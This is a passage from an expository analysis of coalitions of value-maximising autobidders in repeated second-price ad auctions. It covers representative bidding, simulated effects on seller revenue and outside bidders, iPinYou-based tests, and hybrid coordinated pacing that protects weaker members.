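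It remains to find the most value that a single bidder can win while breaking even. If λ⋆ is zero, the answer is immediate, because the coalition can never win more than h in an auction and V(λ⋆) already equals the average of h. If λ⋆ is positive, the proof gives each dollar of surplus the weight λ⋆. A bid of (1 + 1/λ⋆)h then maximises value plus weighted surplus, and the maximum is

V(λ⋆) + λ⋆G(λ⋆) = V(λ⋆),

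because G(λ⋆) is zero. The virtual bidder cannot exceed this sum. Since its own average surplus is at worst slightly negative, its average value can exceed V(λ⋆) only by an amount that vanishes as T grows. Independent bidding therefore yields at most V(λ⋆) in the long run, which is what representative bidding achieves.

The theorem allows coordination to do no better than independent bidding, and the two are likely to perform almost equally when outsiders are weak. For example, two members might have values uniform between 0 and 1 and face outside bids that are almost always close to zero. The higher value averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. Bidding independently, both members could bid about twice their value before the winner's average payment reached 2/3 and used up its surplus. They would win nearly every slot, and the member with the higher value would win each time. Coordination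 would cut their payments almost to nothing but leave hardly any more slots to buy. A classic ring would profit most in this kind of market because it keeps the savings.

### When the coalition can afford every slot

The coalition's long-run behaviour depends on whether it could win every auction and still break even. It could if the highest member value is, on average, at least as large as the outside bid (E[h] ≥ E[d]). G is then positive for every λ above zero, and λ⋆ is zero. The members' bids grow without limit, and the coalition wins almost every auction.

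Two members with uniform values can win every auction even against outside bids drawn from Beta(3,2), and still keep an average surplus of 1/15 per auction, or 1/30 each. Over 10,000 auctions, each member would accumulate an expected surplus of at least 333. At a surplus of 333, a member's multiplier would be exp(−3.33), or about 0.036, and it would bid about 29 times its value.

According to Aggarwal and colleagues, value maximisers that bid optimally often use up either their budget or their RoS allowance, unless spending more could not bring them more value. For example, a coalition that wins every slot has money left over because there are no more to buy.

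Real advertisers would probably reach their budget limits first. In Aggarwal and colleagues' formula for an autobidder with both constraints, the multiplier on value approaches 1/μ as λ approaches zero, where μ is the weight on the budget constraint. An advertiser whose budget binds therefore stops raising its bid at a finite multiple of value. The prediction that the coalition wins almost everything also depends on outsiders not adapting when they start to lose.

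Δ can be negative in a market where λ⋆ is zero, as it is for the two members facing Beta(3,2) bids. A simple identity explains why:

E[h] − E[d] = Δ + S,

where S is the average surplus per auction that the members would earn together if they all bid truthfully. In this market S is 13/105 and Δ is −6/105, which gives 7/105, or 1/15. Since S is never negative, Δ ≥ 0 always implies that λ⋆ is zero, but the reverse does not hold.

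### When the constraint still binds

If the outside bid averages more than h, the coalition would lose money by winning every auction. Suppose the same two members face outside bids from the Beta(4,1) distribution, which has density 4d³ and an average of 4/5. Winning every auction would cost them an average of 4/5 per auction, for an average value of 2/3.

Write c for the factor 1 + 1/λ. If h is above 1/c, the representative bids more than 1, wins for certain and has an average surplus of h − 4/5. If h is below 1/c, it beats only outside bids up to ch, and its average surplus, counting losses as zero, is c⁴h⁵(1 − 4c/5). The higher of two uniform values has density 2h, and averaging over it gives

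G = 4/(7c²) − 8/(21c³) − 2/15.

This is zero at c ≈ 1.57, which corresponds to λ⋆ ≈ 1.75. The coalition's members therefore settle on bidding about 1.57 times their value. They win 73% of auctions, with an average value of 0.568 per auction out of a possible 0.667.

For comparison, suppose two independent members settle at a common multiplier that gives them zero average surplus. Guan and colleagues do not prove that this happens, but the assumption allows a direct calculation for both markets.

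| Outside bid | Independent: auctions won | Independent: value per auction | Representative: auctions won | Representative: value per auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,2), average 0.6 | 83% | 0.615 | Nearly 100% | 0.667 |
| Beta(4,1), average 0.8 | 60% | 0.490 | 73% | 0.568 |

Coordination adds about 8% to the coalition's value against the weaker outsiders and about 16% against the stronger ones. Against the weaker outsiders, members already win most of the slots when they bid independently, so the coalition has fewer additional slots to buy with its savings.

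A large enough coalition can afford to win every slot. The highest of N uniform values averages N/(N + 1), while the competing Beta(4,1) bids average 4/5. Two or three members therefore cannot afford every slot, four can just break even, and five would have some surplus.

The theorem guarantees only slow convergence. In the two-member Beta(4,1) market, the bound allows λ to be more than about a fifth away from λ⋆ in up to 57% of a million auctions. Over 100 million auctions, that limit falls to about 6%. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee a given advertiser more value over a campaign of a few thousand auctions.

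### Whether another rule could win more

Instead of using representative bidding, a coordinator could choose the member with the highest bid, have members take turns, or let several bid at once. Guan and colleagues state in Theorem 4.2 that when Δ is positive, no coordination rule gives the coalition a higher long-run average value than representative bidding, even if the rule ignores the RoS constraint.

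The coalition's best outcome in any auction is to win the slot for the member that values it most, so every rule has an average value of at most E[h]. Representative bidding approaches this limit as the members' multipliers tend to zero, and still leaves them a surplus. The same proof applies whenever λ⋆ is zero, so representative bidding is also optimal for the two members facing Beta(3,2) bids, even though their Δ is negative.

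Optimality here refers only to total value, and other rules can achieve the same total. A coordinator that always entered the highest-value member with the maximum possible bid would win every slot from the first auction, without any learning. In the Beta(3,2) market, this would satisfy the constraint on average. In the Beta(4,1) market, it would raise value from 0.568 to 0.667 per auction but lose 2/15 per auction, so a rule that ignores the constraint can obtain more value than representative bidding.

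Any bidding rule that keeps the coalition as a whole close to breaking even wins at most V(λ⋆) per auction in the long run, even if it lets one member's surplus cover another's losses. This follows from the virtual-bidder argument, which applies however the members choose their bids, as long as the coalition's total deficit grows more slowly than T.

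## What the seller, outside bidders and overall efficiency lose

The coalition saves money at the seller's expense and uses the savings to buy slots that would otherwise go to outside bidders. Guan and colleagues simulated eight markets to measure the coalition's gains. They don't report the seller's revenue, but their figures are enough to calculate most of it.

### Eight simulated markets

Six of the markets are synthetic. In three, every member's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the other three, each member has its own distribution (uniform, Beta or a truncated bell curve), so some members tend to value slots more than others. The last two markets use prices from iPinYou, a Chinese advertising company that released its bidding logs. All members bid with Feng and colleagues' algorithm, and the results are averages over 100 simulations. Campaign length varies from 4,000 to 20,000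 auctions because some markets take longer to settle.

The table gives averages per auction for the whole coalition.

| Members | Values | Outside bid | Auctions | Surplus, independent | Surplus, representative | Value, independent | Value, representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uniform | Uniform, 0 to 0.9 | 4,000 | −0.011 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| 3 | Uniform | Beta(3,2) | 4,000 | −0.049 | 0.153 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
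| 4 | Uniform | Uniform, 0 to 1 | 4,000 | −0.077 | 0.302 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| 2 | Unequal | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.219 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| 3 | Unequal | Beta(3,5) | 20,000 | −0.014 | 0.258 | 0.619 | 0.633 |
| 5 | Unequal | Beta(2,8) | 20,000 | −0.062 | 0.619 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| 4 | iPinYou | iPinYou, scaled up | 20,000 | −0.040 | 0.155 | 0.620 | 0.928 |
| 5 | iPinYou | iPinYou, scaled up | 20,000 | −0.065 | 0.172 | 0.608 | 0.958 |

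Coordination raised both surplus and value in all eight markets. The 95% margins of error are at most 0.0025 in the synthetic markets and 0.016 in the iPinYou markets.

Under independent bidding, the coalition overspent in seven of the eight cases. Much of this deficit comes from learning, because members start by bidding twice their value and bid lower only after losing money. With four uniform members, the average deficit of 0.077 per auction adds up to about 77 per member over 4,000 auctions, enough to bring a member's bid down from 2 to about 1.3 times its value. A longer campaign would spread this loss over more auctions.

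Coordination increased value by 0.4% to 5% in the synthetic markets, compared with 50% and 58% in the iPinYou markets. The synthetic gains were small because members bidding independently already got most of the available value. A coalition cannot get more from a slot than the highest value any member places on it, which averages 0.667, 0.75 and 0.8 in the three uniform markets. Independent members reached about 95% of these limits, and coordinated coalitions came within 0.002 of them.

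In the five-member market, the extreme case, outside bids average only 0.2, so the members win nearly everything even when they compete with each other. Coordination adds 0.6% to their value but raises their surplus from −0.062 to 0.619.

### What the coalition pays

Subtracting surplus from value gives the coalition's average payment per auction.

| Members | Outside bid | Average outside bid | Payment, independent | Payment, representative | Change |
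|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uniform, 0 to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.654 | 0.446 | −32% |
| 3 | Beta(3,2) | 0.6 | 0.761 | 0.595 | −22% |
| 4 | Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.851 | 0.498 | −41% |
| 2 | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.499 | −25% |
| 3 | Beta(3,5) | 0.375 | 0.633 | 0.375 | −41% |
| 5 | Beta(2,8) | 0.2 | 0.876 | 0.200 | −77% |
| 4 | iPinYou, scaled up | Not reported | 0.660 | 0.773 | +17% |
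| 5 | iPinYou, scaled up | Not reported | 0.673 | 0.786 | +17% |

In the synthetic markets, the coordinated coalition wins nearly every slot and pays the outside bid each time, so its average payment is almost exactly the average outside bid.

The seller can earn at most the average outside bid under representative bidding. A winning representative pays the outside bid, and a winning outsider pays no more than its own bid, which is the outside bid. If the outside bid is just the reserve price and the representative bids less, the slot goes unsold and the seller earns nothing. The seller can earn more under independent bidding, because two members competing for a slot can push its price far above the outside bid.

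The seller's revenue includes both these payments and what outsiders pay for the slots they win. Outsiders win more slots when the coalition's members compete, so in the synthetic markets the seller loses more than the table shows. Its loss is at least the coalition's independent payment minus the average outside bid. In the three-member market with Beta(3,2) bids, this minimum is 0.161 per auction, or 21% of the independent payment. In the five-member market, it is 0.676, or 77%.

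### How much of the loss comes from overbidding

The seller's loss also depends on what it would have earned without collusion. Suppose four members face one outsider who bids truthfully, and all five bidders' values are uniformly distributed. The table compares four ways the members might bid. Members who act as independent value maximisers are assumed to settle on a common multiple of value that leaves them no surplus, about 1.27 here.

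| How the members bid | Seller's revenue | Members' surplus | Outsider's surplus | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bid truthfully | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.833 |
| Classic ring of utility maximisers | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.833 |
| Independent value maximisers | 0.811 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.824 |
| Coordinated value maximisers | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.800 |

If everyone bids truthfully, the price is the second-highest of five uniform values, which averages 0.667. Independent value maximisers overbid and raise revenue to 0.811, and coordination cuts it to 0.500. The seller therefore loses 0.311, of which 0.144 is revenue it earned only because the members were overbidding against each other, and 0.167 is the shortfall from truthful bidding. In the simulation, the independent members paid even more, 0.851, because they still had deficits from their early bids.

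A seller could therefore reasonably say that the same conduct cuts its revenue by 38% or by 25%. The 38% figure compares coordination with value maximisers bidding independently, and the 25% figure compares it with the textbook competitive auction. The 38% figure better measures the effect of coordination, because the advertisers would still be value maximisers if each ran its own software.

Low revenue is also weak evidence of collusion, because the bidders' goals alone can cause it. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* examines bidders that maximise the ratio of profit to cost. In its model, first-price auctions earn less than second-price auctions even though nobody colludes, and the learning algorithms it tests do not systematically hold their bids down.

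In the table, a classic ring takes 0.200 from the seller compared with truthful bidding but leaves the outsider's surplus at 0.033. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, prove a more general version of this result for VCG auctions of several identical items. Colluding utility maximisers bid either zero or their true value, win no more items than before, and leave no outsider worse off. Coordinated value maximisers, by contrast, take every slot from the outsider, whose surplus falls from 0.013 to zero. The loss is small in this market because independent overbidding had already taken most of the outsider's surplus.

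### The test with iPinYou prices

In the two iPinYou markets, the coalition pays 17% more when it coordinates. This increase alone doesn't show that the seller gains, because the seller's revenue also depends on what outside winners pay. The test also contains less real-world information than the iPinYou name suggests.

iPinYou bids for advertisers in real-time auctions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset*, describe the logs, which the company published after a bidding competition in 2013. Guan and colleagues use 2,521,630 records from five advertisers, including an online retailer, a software company and a tyre company. The records cover three days in June 2013.

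The logs don't record what a slot is worth to each advertiser, so Guan and colleagues pooled the recorded winning prices and scaled them to between 0 and 1. In every simulated auction, each member draws its value at random from this pool. The outside bid is another draw, multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 2 to keep the competition strong.

They acknowledge that the data shows only winning prices and does not identify the competing bidders or show whether any of them coordinated. The simulation keeps only the distribution of one set of prices from the real market. Because its draws are independent, it loses any tendency of similar advertisers to want the same visitors.

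Those prices are a poor stand-in for values. The dataset lists iPinYou's own bid and the price it paid. According to *Real-time Bidding Strategy in Display Advertising* (2022), iPinYou's software bid a fixed price of 300 for every suitable slot in the June 2013 logs, regardless of how promising the visitor was. The price paid was the highest competing bid, and it is available only for auctions where that bid was lower than iPinYou's.

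The simulated values do not match the paid prices in any obvious way either. Outside bids average 1.5 times the pool's average, and the coordinated coalition cannot pay more than the average outside bid, so a payment of 0.773 implies that the pool averages at least 0.515. In the actual auctions, iPinYou paid about 85 on average, only 0.28 of its bid of 300, so the pool must contain something other than these prices divided by the bid.

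Coordination produces large gains in value partly because outside bids are scaled up by half on average, which makes outsiders strong competitors. Independent members win only about two-thirds as much value as the coordinated coalition, compared with 95% or more in the synthetic markets. The members also drive up the prices they pay by bidding against each other. The highest of four draws averages at least 0.928, so the pool must contain many high prices, and two members will often each draw one. Together, the four independent members pay 0.660 for slots worth 0.620 to them.

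Once the members stop competing, they can afford nearly every slot, because the outside bid averages only about 0.77. The test therefore describes a market in which outsiders win many slots when the coalition's members compete with each other, but few when they cooperate. If the scaling factor ranged from 1 to 3 instead, outside bids would average about 1.03, and the coalition could no longer afford to win everything.

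The seller still loses roughly a fifth of its revenue in this test. This estimate assumes that whenever the four-member coalition wins under independent bidding, the slot goes to the member that values it most. It also assumes that every outside bid comes from a real bidder, not a reserve price. The slots won by outsiders then account for the remaining 0.308 of the coalition's possible value of 0.928. An outsider must pay at least the highest member's bid, which is at least that member's value, so outsiders pay at least 0.308 per auction. With the coalition's payments of 0.660, the seller earns at least 0.968. Under coordination, it earns little more than the 0.773 the coalition pays.

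### When the coalition cannot afford every slot

In all eight markets, the coalition has enough surplus to win everything. The earlier example with two uniform members and outside bids from Beta(4,1) covers a coalition that does not. Beta(4,1) is the distribution of the highest of four uniform numbers, so the outside bid could be the highest bid from four outsiders with uniform values who bid truthfully. The example again assumes that independent members settle at a common multiple of value with no surplus.

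| Average per auction | Independent bidding | Representative bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's value and payment | 0.490 | 0.568 |
| Outsiders' payment | 0.286 | 0.193 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.775 | 0.761 |
| Outsiders' surplus | 0.057 | 0.039 |
| Total value | 0.832 | 0.800 |

The coalition spends everything its RoS constraint allows in both cases, so it pays more when it wins more value. Its payments rise by 0.079, but it takes the extra slots from outsiders, whose payments fall by 0.093, and the seller's revenue falls by 1.8%. The outsiders lose about a third of their surplus.

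The seller's loss depends on competition among the outsiders. If a single outsider made all the Beta(4,1) bids, coordination would raise revenue slightly, from 0.718 to 0.723. A lone outsider pays only what the members force it to pay, so the seller loses less revenue when that outsider loses a slot. The representative also bids a higher multiple of its value than independent members do, which raises the price of the slots the outsider still wins. The outsider again loses about a third of its surplus, so in this kind of market coordination hurts outsiders more reliably than it hurts the seller.

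Aggarwal and colleagues' survey relates the seller's loss to efficiency through liquid welfare, the most that advertisers would be willing to pay for the slots they win. If advertisers have only RoS constraints, with targets of 1, liquid welfare equals the total value of those slots. The seller's revenue cannot exceed liquid welfare, and equals it when every advertiser's constraint binds. If the outsiders in this example were also value maximisers with no surplus left, the seller would collect all the value in the market, and any fall in total value would reduce its revenue by the same amount.

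### How much value is lost

Total value is highest when every slot goes to the bidder that values it most. With four uniform members and one outsider, the maximum is 0.833 per auction. Independent value maximisers reach about 0.824. Coordinated maximisers reach 0.800, because they also win the slots that the outsider values more. Coordination takes 0.311 from the seller but reduces total value by only 0.024. In the Beta(4,1) market, total value falls from 0.832 to 0.800, out of a possible 0.857.

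These figures assume that outsiders bid their true values. If an outsider overbids, the coalition may value the slot more than the outsider does, in which case total value rises when the coalition wins. The iPinYou test doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the factor between 1 and 2 could represent outsiders who have higher values or outsiders who overbid. If they overbid, each outsider's value is another draw from the pool. The five-member results suggest that the highest of five draws averages about 0.958, so a four-member coalition that wins slots worth 0.928 falls only 3% short of the maximum. If the factor represents higher values, the shortfall is larger.

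Autobidding can be inefficient without any coalition. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) notes that the VCG auction, which is efficient for utility maximisers, can yield only half the possible total value when bidders are value maximisers. In a second-price example with two slots, advertiser A values the first at $10 and the second at $1, while advertiser B values only the second, also at $10, and bids that amount. A gets the first slot for nothing and spends its $10 of surplus on outbidding B for the second. A wins $11 of value for $10, which satisfies its constraint, but the total value would have been $20 if B had won the second slot.

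Total value can approach half the maximum, but it cannot fall below half if every bidder bids at least its value and meets its RoS constraint. When a slot goes to a bidder other than the advertiser that values it most, the winner pays at least that advertiser's bid, which is at least that advertiser's value. The maximum therefore exceeds the actual total value by no more than the winners' payments. The RoS constraints keep total payments from exceeding the actual total value, so the maximum is at most twice that value.

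Representative bidding satisfies the conditions of this argument because the member with the highest value bids. Coordination can still reduce the total value, but not below half the maximum, as long as outsiders also bid at least their values and everyone meets the constraint. This guarantee would no longer hold if a coordinator kept the member with the highest value from bidding. For example, a member that values a slot at $1 could win it for nothing while a partner that values it at $10 stays out.

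Several papers extend or sharpen the guarantee for markets without coalitions. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) proves that when all autobidders use its learning algorithm, expected liquid welfare is at least half the maximum, even if the bids never settle. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) shows that first-price auctions also achieve at least half the maximum liquid welfare when the bidders are value maximisers. If utility maximisers also take part, the guarantee falls to 1/2.18, or about 46%.

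Better outcomes may exist but be impractical to find. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in second-price auctions with RoS constraints, it is NP-hard to decide whether any stable outcome achieves even slightly more than half the maximum total value, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large market. Finding a stable outcome with close to the highest revenue is harder still. A platform therefore cannot count on steering its autobidders to the best outcome, whether or not some of them form a coalition.

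A guarantee for the whole market also does little to protect a particular outsider, because a coalition could take all of a small advertiser's slots while total value stayed close to its maximum. *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (2022) derives a lower limit on the share of its value under the efficient allocation that a single advertiser keeps. The limit shrinks as the other advertisers' value grows relative to its own. For a small advertiser it can be negative and so guarantee nothing, though the paper also offers a tighter version that counts only some of the competitors.

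### If outsiders also learn

The analysis so far assumes that outsiders keep bidding in the same way however many slots they lose. Guan and colleagues consider this reasonable if each auction attracts a fresh sample from a large population of outsiders. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets*, make the same assumption and describe it as a standard approximation for a large number of outside bidders. It suits a small agency in a busy exchange, but is less suitable when the outsiders are a few large advertisers that meet the same coalition in thousands of auctions and use their own autobidders.

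Suppose the outsider in the four-member market is also a value maximiser and uses the same algorithm as the members. When all five bid independently, they settle on bidding 1.25 times their value. The second-highest of five uniform values averages 4/6, so the winner pays 1.25 × 4/6 = 5/6 (0.833) on average. The highest value also averages 5/6, so the bidders keep no surplus on average and the seller collects the full value.

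When the four members begin to coordinate, they pay less, accumulate surplus and raise their bids. The outsider wins less often, but its average surplus does not change. Let r be 1.25 divided by the multiple of value that the representative bids. The outsider wins value worth r⁴/6 per auction and pays the same amount, so its algorithm gets no signal, on average, to raise or lower its bids. The coalition eventually wins almost every slot and pays 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625.

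The seller's revenue falls by 25%, from 0.833 to 0.625. With the truthful outsider, it fell by 38%, from 0.811 to 0.500. The learning outsider protects the seller somewhat because it keeps overbidding even after it stops winning, as lost auctions leave its multiplier unchanged. It pays nothing for these losing bids, but they still set the price the coalition pays.

The exact balance in this example depends on the uniform distributions. In other markets, the outsider's surplus could fall as the coalition raises its bids. The outsider would then lower its bids toward its value, making slots cheaper for the coalition. An outsider with a budget could instead bid more after losing slots, because Feng and colleagues' algorithm raises its bids when it underspends. The coalition would then pay a higher price.

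The bids may also never settle, or may settle differently depending on where they start. Aggarwal and colleagues report that even two autobidders can have two stable outcomes, and that their initial multipliers determine which one they reach.

New outside bidders would limit the damage more reliably. For utility maximisers in a VCG auction, Kudva and colleagues prove that adding as many independent bidders as there are colluders restores expected total value to at least its level without collusion, provided all values come from the same distribution. Extra bidders also help against value maximisers. If the four-member coalition faced five truthful outsiders instead of one, the highest outside bid would average 0.833 instead of 0.5. The coalition's highest value averages only 0.8, so the coalition could no longer afford to win every slot.

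## Who gains inside the coalition and what keeps members in

When all members draw their values from the same distribution, they share the gains from coordination about equally, but an agency's clients are rarely so alike. A national retailer may value most visitors more than a local shop does, and would then represent the coalition in most auctions. Guan and colleagues extend their results to members with different distributions, but only for the coalition's total gain.

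### Unequal members

Their Theorem 5.1 covers surplus. If Δ ≥ 0, then for every algorithm that never bids below value,

expected total surplus under representative bidding − expected total surplus under independent bidding ≥ TΔ.

The proof is the one for identical members without its last step, which divided the gain equally among them.

Suppose a strong member values a slot at $10 or $2 with equal probability, and a weak member always values it at $4. The outside bid is $1 or $6, also with equal probability.

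| Strong member's value | Outside bid | Representative | Saving | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | Strong | $3 | 0 |
| $10 | $6 | Strong | 0 | 0 |
| $2 | $1 | Weak | $1 | 0 |
| $2 | $6 | Weak | 0 | $2 |

Δ averages $0.50 over the four cases. The strong member's auctions contribute $0.75 and the weak member's contribute −$0.25, so the weak member can lose even though the guarantee holds for the total. If the members bid truthfully when acting alone and high enough to win every auction when coordinated, the strong member's average surplus rises from $2.50 to $3.25, while the weak member's falls from $0.50 to $0.25.

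Theorem 5.2 covers value. For each member i, Guan and colleagues define a margin

Δᵢ = E[(vᵢ − d) · 1{member i has the highest value}],

where d is the outside bid. This is the average surplus per auction that the member would earn if it won every auction in which it was the representative. If every member's margin is positive, coordinated mirror-descent bidders win at least as much total value in the long run as independent ones, and as much as any other coordination rule could achieve. The members' bids then grow without limit, as they do when identical members can afford every slot.

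In the example, the margins are $3.25 and $0.25, so the theorem applies. When both members use Feng and colleagues' algorithm, the long-run averages per auction are as follows.

| | Independent bidding | Representative bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Strong member's value | $6 | $5 |
| Strong member's surplus | About 0 | $3.25 |
| Weak member's value | 0 | $2 |
| Weak member's surplus | About 0 | $0.25 |
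| Total value | $6 | $7 |

Total value rises, but the strong member loses a sixth of its own value. Under independent bidding, both members start by bidding twice their value. The strong member wins the slots it values at $10, pays the weak member's bid of $8, and raises its bids because it is making a profit. The weak member pays $4 or $6 for the remaining slots and breaks even or loses money, so it lowers its bids. Once the weak member's bid has fallen to $6, the strong member can afford every slot, since it pays $6 per slot for an average value of $6.

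Coordination gives the weak member back the slots that it values more than its partner does. A member therefore loses value whenever, bidding alone, it would have used its surplus to outbid a partner that values the slot more. Guan and colleagues also observed, in simulations with unequal members, that some members might not gain value even though the total rose. They leave open how to design a rule that benefits every member.

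### Budgets and the starving of weak members

An agency can't expect to keep clients who would do better alone. *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* therefore aims for every member to earn at least as much as it would by bidding independently. Its bidders maximise utility and have budgets but no return-on-spend (RoS) constraint. To make its budget last, a bidder with value v bids v/(1 + μ), where the budget weight μ rises when the bidder spends more than its average budget per round and falls when it spends less.

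Chen and colleagues first prove that the coordinator only needs to consider plans in which at most one member bids in each auction. Given any plan that respects the budgets, the coordinator can keep the highest member's bid in each auction and set the rest to zero. The same member then wins the same slots and never pays more. The argument also holds for value maximisers, since the winner keeps its value and its surplus cannot fall. The coordinator still has to decide which member bids in each auction and how much.

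Coordinated pacing, the simpler algorithm, selects the member with the highest budget-adjusted bid to compete in each auction. If all members have the same budget and value distribution, each earns strictly more in the long run than under independent bidding, and the coalition maximizes its total surplus. If members are unequal, however, the algorithm can leave the weak ones with little or nothing.

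For example, suppose a strong member values every slot at 1 and has a budget of 1/8 per auction. A weak member has values uniform between 0 and 1 and an ample budget, and there are no outside bids. Under independent bidding, the strong member pays the weak member's bid for each slot it wins. It can afford only the slots where that bid is below 1/2, so it lowers its own bid to 1/2, and the weak member wins the rest at that price. Under coordinated pacing, the strong member pays nothing, so it never needs to lower its bid. It is always the representative, and the weak member gets no slots.

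### How hybrid coordinated pacing protects each member

The second algorithm, hybrid coordinated pacing, prevents this by simulating the competition that coordination has removed. Each member has two budget weights. The internal weight ν determines what it would have bid alone, and the external weight μ determines what it bids in the real auction. Each auction then runs as follows.

1. Each member submits an internal bid of v/(1 + ν), or its remaining budget if that is lower.
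2. The member with the highest internal bid becomes the representative. It bids v/(1 + μ) in the real auction, again up to its remaining budget, and the others bid zero.
3. The coordinator works out what the representative would have paid under independent bidding. If its internal bid would have beaten the outside bid, this is the larger of the outside bid and the next-highest internal bid. Otherwise it is zero.
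4. Every member updates ν using this hypothetical payment, which is zero for members that did not bid.
5. Every member updates μ using its actual payment, but μ may not exceed ν.
6. The coordinator subtracts the actual payment from the representative's budget.

The limit on μ keeps the real bid at least as high as the internal one, so the representative wins the real auction whenever it would have won alone. Winning gives the coordinator the outside price it needs for step 3. The internal weights then change exactly as they would if the members were competing. Each member has the same chances to win as before but pays less, and it can use the savings to bid higher against outsiders.

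In the example, the strong member now represents the coalition only when the weak member's value is below 1/2. The average surplus per auction compares as follows.

| | Strong member | Weak member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bidding | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Coordinated pacing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hybrid coordinated pacing | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Protecting the weak member costs the coalition an eighth of its possible surplus.

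Chen and colleagues prove that under the hybrid algorithm no member has a lower long-run average surplus than under independent bidding, and at most one member fails to gain. The proof requires each member's average spending to respond in a regular way to the budget weights, a condition they did not check in their main experiments. One member may gain nothing because its partners never raised its price. In their example of two members without budget limits, the first has values between 0 and 2, the second has values either between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and the outside bid is always at least 1. The first member wins only when its partner's value is below 1, so it was already paying the outside bid under independent bidding.

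Their tests support the guarantee. In a market much like the one above, with outside bids of zero, they averaged results over 1,000 runs of 20,000 auctions each. The weak member earned less under coordinated pacing than under independent bidding, but the hybrid algorithm gave it chances to win at lower cost. They then built coalitions of 5 and 15 members from iPinYou's bidding records and ran each setting 20 times, with 20,000 auctions per run. Average budgets ranged from 0.01 to 1 per auction, with values scaled to between 0 and 1. Both algorithms raised total surplus substantially, and by more when budgets were larger. Coordinated pacing produced a slightly higher total but divided the gains less evenly and could leave a member worse off. Gains per member were smaller in the larger coalition because more members shared the same number of slots.

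The size of the gains in the iPinYou test may not carry over to other markets. Under independent bidding, the coalition's total surplus fell towards zero as budgets grew. A utility maximiser with a large budget bids its value, so the winner keeps at least the gap between its value and the next member's, unless an outsider sets the price. A total surplus near zero therefore suggests that the members' values were almost identical, which would fit the fixed price that iPinYou's software bid for every slot in this period. Bidders with nearly identical values gain the most when they stop competing with each other.

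### Paying members to stay

A coordinator that can move money between members has an easier task. It can choose the bids that maximise the total and then divide the proceeds. Romano, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions*, study an agency that pays the seller and charges each client i an amount qᵢ, which may be negative. The agency maximises the total surplus of its clients and itself, subject to two conditions:

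expected value of client i's slots − qᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every client i,

Σ qᵢ ≥ expected total payment to the seller.

Here tᵢ is the surplus that client i could earn by leaving. The first condition keeps clients in, and the second stops the agency from losing money. For a truthful auction, Romano and colleagues suggest setting tᵢ to what the client would earn if everyone bid without coordination. A feasible plan then always exists, because the agency can enter truthful bids.

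Suppose two clients value a slot at $10 and $8, there are no outside bids, and the clients could earn $2 and $1 on average by leaving. The agency should win the slot for the $10 client at a price of zero, charge that client $1 and pay it to the $8 client, which leaves them with $9 and $1.

Romano and colleagues consider it more realistic that an agency can't pay its clients, because it might lose customers if some paid and others received money in the same auction. The agency then has to compensate the $8 client with slots. If it enters that client alone in one auction out of eight, chosen at random, the client earns its $1 on average. Total surplus falls from $10 to $9.75 because the slot sometimes goes to the client that values it less. Romano and colleagues give efficient algorithms that come as close as desired to the best plan, both with and without payments, provided that the conditions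 for keeping clients in may also be relaxed slightly.

Chen and colleagues reject transfers altogether, arguing that advertisers enter auctions to get their products seen and not simply as a financial investment. Guan and colleagues, however, consider a higher total surplus desirable partly because members could redistribute it.

Money is useful to a value maximiser only if its constraint binds. In the example with the strong and weak members, the strong member ends with $3.25 of surplus per auction that it cannot use. More money would not make up for the value it has lost, because the only slots left to buy are its partner's. The strong member wins every slot under independent bidding, so no plan can give it as much value and still leave slots for the weak member.

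A payment between members does help if the higher outside bid is $8 instead of $6. The weak member's margin is then −$0.25, and it can afford only three-quarters of the $8 slots for which it is the representative. A payment of $0.25 per auction from the strong member would let the weak member win all of them, if its software subtracted the payment from its spending. The weak member's value would rise from $1.75 to $2 per auction, and the strong member would lose only surplus it had no use for.

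### Whether a silenced member can gain by cheating

In the classic ring, members have no reason to break the agreement during the auction. If the member with the $10 value bids that amount, the partner with the $8 value can win only by paying at least $10, a loss of at least $2. The partner is therefore better off not bidding, even if nobody enforces the agreement.

The same is true of value maximisers whose constraints bind. For example, the two uniform members facing Beta(4,1) outside bids both bid about 1.57 times their value. The silenced member has the lower value, so it would have lost even if it had bid by its usual rule. To win its partner's slot, it would have to pay more than 1.57 times its own value and give up slots that it buys more cheaply.

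A value maximiser with unused surplus has more reason to cheat. Suppose the $10 member bids $12 and its $8 partner has $5 of unused surplus. If the partner secretly bids $13, it wins the slot, which is worth $8 to it, and pays $12. Its surplus covers the $4 loss, and it gains $8 of value.

The representative's rising bids limit this temptation but don't remove it. After 10,000 auctions in the Beta(3,2) market, each of the two members has a surplus of about 333 and bids about 29 times its value. A member that cheats then loses at least 28 for each unit of value it takes, so its surplus buys at most 12 units of extra value, compared with about 3,300 that it wins by cooperating. But the RoS constraint applies to the whole campaign, so a member can spend its surplus before earning it. At the start the representative bids only twice its value, so the same surplus could buy up to 333 units of extra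 value, a gain of about 10%. A cheater that simply outbid its partner in the first few hundred auctions would gain about a third of that.

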